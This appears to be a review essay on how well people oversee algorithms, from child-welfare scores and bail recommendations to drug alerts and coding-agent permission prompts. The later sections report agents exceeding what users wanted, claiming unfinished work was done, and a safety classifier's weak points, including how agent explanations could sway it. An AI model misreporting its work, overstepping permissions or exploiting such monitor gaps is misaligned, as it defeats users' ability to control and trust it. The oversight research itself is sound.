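In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns a family's records from welfare, criminal justice and other public services into a score from 1 to 20. A high score means the county is relatively likely to take a child into care, or that someone is likely to report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

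Some of the scores were wrong. When the tool fetched a family's records, a fault in the database queries returned zeros for some entries, so part of the history was missing from the calculation. The fault accidentally created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose, because staff saw false scores about real children. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one on the screen. They left out reports the county was legally required to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

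Workers seem to have recognised that many of the other scores were wrong. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families investigated. The workers were therefore finding families who needed help, not just families whom the corrected formula would have scored higher.

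The workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the families whom the fault had wrongly put in the mandatory group, compared with 34% of that group as a whole. This may be because a worker who opens the file can see an earlier case that the score left out, but nothing so obvious is missing when a score is too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did as well as they did. They still had the call and the full records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might do worse. The screen also showed a number with no explanation. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the file.

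Among families whose correct score belonged in the mandatory group, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to explain, because the county had investigated 58% of such families before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. If the mandatory label had caused that rise, families who lost the label because of the fault should have been investigated less often. Too few families may have lost it for the difference to show, or having the tool may have led workers to examine the records more carefully, whatever score it displayed.

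### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to review new reports, of which they investigate about 30%. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams heard the details of each call before opening the tool, which showed a score from 1 to 20 for a random selection of families and nothing for the others. The score rated the risk that the county would place the child in foster care within two years.

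The score depended mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and not at all on the new allegation. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury. The study's main measure, which combined six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 5% of the time. All six kinds of visit were less common, though no single difference was conclusive. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six in advance but not the way to combine them, which makes the result a little less secure.

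The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Teams that saw scores also made safer decisions about which families not to investigate. Among uninvestigated children with the top score of 20, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team hadn't seen the score, but only 0.1 above when it had.

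A score can improve decisions in this way if it changes what people pay attention to. With the tool, teams' notes were about 7% more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 6.5% more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" or "prior". Grimon and Mills think that workers needed less effort to piece together a family's history with the score, so they could ask what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those with long discussions or notes that expressed uncertainty. Following the score mechanically might have wasted visits, because the agency had already investigated 30% of the top-scoring children in the previous year.

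The notes are weak evidence, since the changes were small and counting words is a crude measure of attention. The trial also can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

The law prevented a direct test of whether the county would have done better still by investigating the families with the highest scores, so Grimon and Mills estimated the outcome using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, the teams with scores still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that the score helped the teams, but weaker evidence that the teams did better than the score alone would have.

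The findings on race are even weaker. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores, and with the tool this gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children. An early version of the paper also reported a highly significant narrowing of differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others, but that result came from a software error. The corrected estimate is still large but not statistically significant.

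The agency had deliberately kept the current allegation out of the algorithm, and the workers knew this. That may have helped them avoid counting the same evidence twice, a mistake made by the radiologists that Agarwal and colleagues studied. The allegation gave the workers evidence that wasn't in the score, although the teams also looked up much of the history that was. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving an algorithm more data isn't always better when a person makes the final decision, but this is a conjecture because they didn't test one with more data.

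### What a detained defendant would have done

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being rearrested before trial. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention. The judge also gets a report with facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as a full description of the charges, signs of mental illness and whether the defendant is homeless. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

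The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

Many of these overrides can't be marked right or wrong. If a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the court finds out whether that person misbehaves, but if a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes are observed. Comparing only the released defendants would be misleading, since judges may have detained people for good reasons that the score doesn't capture. The Colorado trial avoided the problem because hospital records covered children whether or not the county had investigated them.

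Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare that judge with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. This tests whether the judge chooses whom to release better than the algorithm does, and it doesn't penalize a judge for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

The judge's misconduct rate is known, but the algorithm's has to be estimated, because real judges detained some of the low-scoring 80%. This is possible because the court assigns defendants to judges more or less at random within a shift, so all the judges see similar defendants. To take invented numbers, suppose judges who release 80% of the low-scoring group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases the whole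 group gives an estimate of 14% for the algorithm. Repeating this for different score cut-offs gives a figure to compare with each judge's. Some judges did release nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers usually didn't have to extend the trend far.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points.

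The result depends heavily on the random assignment of judges. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious method extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. It still puts the share at 87% or more.

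By a rough calculation from the study's averages, the judges may have detained people who were on the whole less of a risk than those they released. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct. The estimated rate if the judges had released everyone is 14.7%. Since they released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of about 9% among those they detained. That number is very uncertain, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would produce a large error in the rate for the much smaller detained group.

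Two other goals the judges might have had don't seem to explain their performance. They weren't simply concentrating on serious crime, since Angelova and colleagues got nearly the same result when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The less accurate judges don't seem to have sacrificed accuracy for racial fairness either. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on fairness, measured by differences in release between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

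### What the better judges did

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show reliably which ones, so Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm and the rest. They called the second group high-skill, although it could include a judge with an 85% probability of doing worse.

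The two groups overrode the algorithm for defendants who looked similar on paper, and did so about equally often, so an agreement rate would not have distinguished them. Years of experience or a law degree would not have distinguished them either. Police work was the only background that clearly mattered. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

To test whether private information explained the difference between the better and weaker judges, the researchers built a formula that predicted judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than this formula, so whatever else they took into account added noise. The clinicians in the 1970 study of personality tests had similarly done worse than formulas based on their own judgements. The better judges outperformed the formula, so some of the other information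 they used must have been useful.

In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting money bail, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic facts such as race. Court records also suggest that the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

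All the judges had reports with the same kinds of private facts, so having information the algorithm lacks is not enough to override well. The judge also has to know which facts predict misconduct, and that is hard to learn from bail decisions because a judge never finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues propose teaching judges to concentrate on the facts that matter. A court could also let only the good judges override, but it would first have to identify them. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases did predict their performance in the second half, so the differences between judges are real, but the estimates are noisy, and a court that relied on them would sometimes restrict the wrong judge.

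### A recommendation to point to

A judge may follow a recommendation without believing it contains new information. Judges in Kentucky already saw defendants' risk scores before June 2011, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary of the research in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. From that month they also got recommendations, but only for cases with scores below a cut-off. McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025) that the predictions stayed the same, so any change in decisions must have come from the recommendations.

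In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. A judge who releases someone takes the blame if that person commits a crime, but can point to the official advice if it recommended release. In a 2025 version of the paper, Albright describes the results as consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes.

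In signal detection terms, the recommendation would then be moving the judge's threshold without changing sensitivity. The data also fit a less cynical explanation. A score such as 9 doesn't specify a decision, and some judges may have taken the recommendation as sincere guidance on where to set the threshold.

Judges' behaviour around elections also suggests that they think about blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra agreement with the algorithm did little for public safety. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that judges use risk scores partly to manage their own legitimacy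 under legal, bureaucratic and political pressures.

According to interviews with 23 criminal judges and other legal officials, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges in one state routinely ignored a tool for predicting reoffending. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some didn't know that their courts were supposed to be using it.

### Harsh marks from a machine

Real cases seldom show whether people would treat the same advice differently if it came from a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, because the exercise had either four right answers and deserved 8, or one right answer and deserved 2. The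 researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had suggested the mark and the rest that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

| Average distance from the fair mark | "Colleague" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion three points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggestion three points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or 14%. The study's headline figure of 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for teachers' characteristics and gives a difference of 0.3 points. When the suggestion was too generous, whether teachers thought it came from an AI made no clear difference, though the estimate is imprecise.

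Seeing a suggested mark affected teachers more than whether it was attributed to an AI or a colleague. Teachers could have worked out the fair mark by counting the right answers and doubling the total. On average, their marks were still off by about half the original error or more, even when they thought the suggestion came from a colleague. Better training about AI might remove the extra deference to the machine but leave most of this problem.

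Teachers may have left some of the remaining distance deliberately. In their comments, they mentioned pupils with learning difficulties or abusive families, and one asked how to mark a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. The exercise included no such details, but a teacher used to making allowances might leave a generous mark alone out of habit. In a real class, where the teacher knows the pupil, that could be a considered decision rather than a missed error. Referees do something similar when they overlook a trivial foul to keep a match calm.

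Goulas and colleagues conclude that a harsh mark was more convincing from an AI than from a colleague because it made the AI seem competent, and they attribute about 73% of the effect to perceived ability. This explanation is shaky, because they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both harsh and generous marks, although the difference was smaller for harsh ones. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

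The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as good with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology supervise it better.

Other experiments don't show a general tendency to defer to machines or to harsh advice. The label made no such difference in the clinical decision support experiments described earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted ones that were mistakenly high. The Greek result may be specific to marking, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that a task with an answer key leaves out the ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue of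 real grading.

### Does oversight excuse bad algorithms?

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them, and some now do so by law. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide this oversight. He concluded from research on human behaviour that people generally can't.

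He argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless. An agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by saying that a person will check its output. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame that person, and the algorithm's flaws remain. He also warns against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as a cure, in a co-written article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021).

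Green proposes moving the burden from the individual supervisor to the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify doing so and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The child-protection studies are the best evidence against his pessimism. Allegheny's workers often disregarded scores that were wrong, and Colorado's teams made better decisions with a score than without one. Oversight can evidently work, at least when staff have information that the algorithm lacks and know how to use it. The bail judges show that these conditions can't be assumed. Unlike the Colorado teams, they worked alone, decided largely from a written report, and never found out what the people they jailed would have done. No study has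 separated the effects of these differences, so it's hard to say which mattered.

But this reply doesn't weaken the case for most of Green's remedy. He wants agencies to produce evidence like the Colorado trial, and that trial's results are weak evidence of what would happen with a different tool or different staff. The city in the bail study began using risk scores in the mid-2000s, but the estimates of what its judges' overrides achieved date from 2023. If the city had tested the overrides early on, it could have changed the judges' training or limited their discretion many years sooner.

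Allegheny also supports part of his argument about flawed algorithms. Its workers made up for wrong scores one family at a time, apparently without realising the tool was faulty. Good supervisors can keep a broken algorithm from doing much damage, but this also makes the fault harder to notice. So an agency has to check the scores as well as the decisions people make with them. The county eventually found the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues praise it for making the problem public, which they say few organisations do.

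## Prescribers and programmers: warnings and permission requests answered by habit

Hospital doctors answer prompts all day, as do programmers who use coding agents, and few of those prompts should change what they do. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software may warn about an allergy, a dose or an interaction with another drug. A coding agent may pause for its user's approval before running the next command.

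Doctors habitually override warnings because most don't matter for the patient in front of them, while programmers habitually accept permission requests because most commands are harmless. In both jobs, the habitual answer is the one that lets people get back to work. This leads doctors to override warnings they should have followed and programmers to approve commands they should have rejected.

### Drug warnings

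Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, examined 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings. Experts who reviewed the cases judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

The range is wide partly because the warnings differ so much. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found that about 60% of overrides at one large teaching hospital were appropriate. The figure was 98% for warnings about duplicate drugs, but only about 2% for suggestions to change a drug because of the patient's poor kidney function.

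Reading every warning properly takes a lot of time. As an invented example, suppose a doctor gets 100 warnings a day, five of them matter, and each takes ten seconds to read. Reading them all takes about 17 minutes, or more than three minutes for each warning that matters. Suppose also that the doctor catches 90% of the important warnings by reading and 20% by glancing for two seconds before clicking.

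| | Warnings shown | Important ones shown | Time | Important ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 100 | 5 | 17 min | 4.5 |
| Clicks by habit | 100 | 5 | 3 min | 1 |
| Reads a filtered list | 20 | 4 | 3 min | 3.6 |

The filter hides one of the five important warnings, but a doctor using it catches more than three times as many of them as one who answers by habit, in the same time. Even if the filter hid three, the doctor would catch more than by habit, though fewer than by reading all 100 warnings carefully. The case for filtering therefore depends on whether people read long lists carefully.

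Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. If the drop compounds, a visit with six reminders leads to about as many acceptances as a visit with one. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to be more complicated, though, so alert fatigue may not be the whole explanation.

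Sorting warnings by severity seems to help. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same interaction checker. The first displayed all warnings alike, while the second varied the display by severity and blocked the most dangerous orders outright. Doctors complied with 34% of the most severe warnings at the first hospital and all of them at the second, where the block left little choice. The moderately severe warnings are more informative because doctors could still override them. They accepted 10% of these at the first hospital and 29% at the second. With only two hospitals, some other difference between them could explain part of the gap.

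Blocking prescriptions can delay treatment that patients need. In a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* reports that clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of the time in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. Doctors sometimes have information the system lacks that justifies prescribing a risky pair, and a block makes it hard for them to act on it.

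### What programmers approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August. Neither figure includes commands that ran without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with every permission check switched off.

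Careful people would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all commands were safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment to see whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

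That decline could mean that the testers got worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, or only that they became more reluctant to refuse any command. Ordinary users reject 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands at that rate throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2, and by the end they could hardly tell the two kinds apart. If their refusals of safe commands fell from 3% to 0.5%, their d′ didn't change. The published results don't include refusals of safe commands, so we can't tell which happened.

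The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. People who approve quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so some of the late decline may reflect which testers got that far rather than any effect of the prompts on them.

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Only one in seven of Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous command. They were different people, but if half of them also read requests carefully,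 I would expect more of them to have noticed, unless careful reading often isn't enough.

The prompt itself may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and a programmer can't tell what that is from the prompt, however carefully they read it. The reports have no comparison group, so they don't show how risky it is to switch prompts off.

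### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found little sign that those who carefully review an agent's code are also more careful about permissions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance.

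The two checks catch different mistakes. A command can delete a database or send a password to a website without leaving any trace in the finished code. But only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what has changed, were however less likely to approve several risky types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

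All of this is self-reported, and the sample is unusual because the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly for being completed too quickly.

### From approving to watching

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often. New users let the agent run every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises to more than 40% with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's own study, reports that new users interrupt 5% of turns (the work that follows one message from the user) and experienced users about 9%.

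Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That may well be sensible, but the data can't show that it catches more errors, because nobody graded the actions that users let through. Users can also interrupt more turns while interrupting a smaller share of actions. If a beginner's agent takes five actions per turn, interrupting 5% of turns means 1 interruption per 100 actions. If an expert's agent takes 15, interrupting 9% of turns means only 0.6. Those action counts are invented, but experienced users do seem to set longer tasks. The people who stay for hundreds of sessions and those who give up may also have differed from the start.

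Most interruptions probably have little to do with danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Watching the agent is a good way to catch a misunderstanding, because the agent keeps working on the wrong thing for minutes, but a command that deletes a folder finishes before anyone can stop it.

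### Reviewing a long run

The longer an agent works alone, the more its user has to rely on the finished work to judge what it did. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers found unfamiliar code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests only cover the cases their author thought of, and a coding agent may have written the tests for its own code.

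Most of Wu's respondents (83%) said agents had reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. Forty-one percent said agents often reported a task as finished when parts were missing or broken.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans are written in ordinary language and arrive before the work is done, and the user knows best what the work is for. But many of these rejections must be requests for something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

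People can also engage closely with an agent's reasoning and still adopt the conclusion it favours. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts study a data set with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical choices, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts chose it 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

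Neither option was wrong, so analysts who followed the agent didn't miss an error, and for any one of them it may have been a reasonable way to save effort. It becomes a problem when hundreds of analysts use the same agent and all lean the same way. A colleague reading their explanations couldn't tell that the agent was the reason.

### What replaced the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. In this mode the agent doesn't need approval to read files or to edit inside the project, where the user can undo changes. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in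 a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides again what to allow.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't influence the classifier towards a bad decision, and found that it failed to flag more of the commands it should have when they were included. Human supervisors usually get the explanations, and the analysts in the coin-flip trial repeated the ones they were given.

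The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester experiment, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six that the classifier allowed, so combining their refusals with the classifier's would have raised the total from 937 to 943. They refused only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, where their review could have helped most, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

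These dangers were obvious, and real ones can be subtler. In March the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, accepts that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode.

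Results from real use are less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

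Other companies are adding similar features. In *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak announced one for the coding tool Cursor, arguing that people stop reading repeated prompts carefully.

### Does supervising wear people out?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the damage goes beyond inattention and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to get the work done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, so the user resorts to shortcuts. The user also gets out of practice, as in Bainbridge's ironies of automation, and becomes worse at spotting mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which developers train AI models partly on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour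 confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next user's checking worse.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. The testers' results are consistent with fatigue within a session, which a break might cure. As evidence of lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, which wasn't randomised, along with research on students and writers, and personal accounts. They present the feedback loop as a possibility, and I know of no measurement of it.

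They suggest changing both the software and the job. Developers could have the agent make users record their own view before a consequential step, or ask them what assumption their approval rests on. The agent could also finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, instead of asking about each. Employers could provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, and avoid output targets that penalize careful checking. They could also measure the checking by tracking whether review times shrink as tasks get harder, or by planting known errors to see who catches them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it.

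They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise. The second is that better logs and explanations will be enough, and they reply that tired people don't read them. The third is that well-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary, and they reply that perfect agents are neither realistic nor desirable.

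A weaker version of the third objection is harder to dismiss. Step-by-step approval can stop being worthwhile before agents are perfect, because a supervisor of fixed ability can add less as errors become rarer. That is an argument against asking for approval of every action, but not against asking about the few that could do serious damage.

### Choosing when to ask

Whether a prompt is worth showing depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, g the chance that the user would catch it, H the harm in lost time and t the time the prompt takes. Asking pays if

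p × g × H > t

Suppose a harmful command takes ten hours to fix and a prompt takes ten seconds. If a user catches 90% of harmful commands, prompting saves time overall when at least one command in about 3,200 is harmful. At the testers' average catch rate of 13.6%, at least one in about 490 must be harmful, and at the 5% they managed late in a session, one in 180. The formula leaves out the possibility that each needless prompt lowers the catch rate, g, for later prompts.

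Mitchell's remedies also become practical when there are fewer prompts. A question that takes 20 seconds to answer would add 33 minutes to a day with 100 prompts, but less than two minutes to a day with five.

Letting users write the rules in advance doesn't necessarily reduce the number of permission requests. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote their own policies blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or left it to an automated reviewer. Participants who could set standing rules mostly chose "ask", and people then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. In another study they summarise, 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end, though this doesn't show that they caught more problems that way.

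In Wu's survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Ambiguous instructions are also the classifier's main weakness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without saying whether the agent could force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history. Only the user knew whether they would have allowed that, and the agent could have found out by asking one question.

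## Experiments on display, order and time limits

The designer of a permission prompt, scan viewer or risk score decides what the supervisor sees, in what order and for how long. In a workplace, these choices tend to change at the same time as the staff, the caseload and the machine, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can change one factor at a time and use cases with known answers.

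These experiments sacrifice realism. Most participants are online workers doing short tasks for a few dollars, and the AI typically gives bad advice in a quarter to a half of the cases. A design that makes people more sceptical will look better with such an AI than with one that is wrong one time in twenty. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which way a design shifts people's reliance on the AI than of whether that shift would help in a particular job.

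### Advice before or after the person's own answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 316 people prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each alien had its own symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the best medicine accounted for the most symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one (worth half marks) 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%.

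Some participants saw the recommendation together with the question. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Some in each group also saw two countdowns, one for the 20-minute session and one of 60 seconds for each alien, although nothing happened when the 60 seconds ran out. "Poor advice followed" in the table is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people gave as their final answer.

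| | Score | Seconds per alien | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown, no AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| No countdown, advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No countdown, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Countdown, no AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Countdown, advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Countdown, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

With the countdown, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster and followed poor advice more often. The order made no clear difference to any outcome when there was no countdown. The accumulation model predicts this pattern if early advice gives the machine's answer a head start, because the effect of a head start grows under time pressure and largely disappears with ample time.

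The scores under time pressure were nearly equal, even though the group that saw the advice first followed much more of the poor advice. Poor advice made up 40% of all advice, so a difference of 15 percentage points meant that this group followed poor advice in six more cases per hundred. In each case they could lose at most a full mark if the advice was wrong and half a mark if it was second-best, so the total loss was at most about 4.5 marks per hundred. The actual gap was two marks, which is small enough to be chance. Some of these people would have got the alien wrong anyway, and they may also have followed more of the good advice, a benefit that a measure of over-reliance leaves out.

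At these speeds, people who see advice first treat about 88 aliens an hour and earn 65 marks, while those who answer first treat 65 aliens and earn 50 marks. Showing advice first is better if untreated patients come to harm while they wait. If the number of cases is fixed and a missed error is serious, answering first is worth the extra 14 seconds per case, because people follow bad advice less often.

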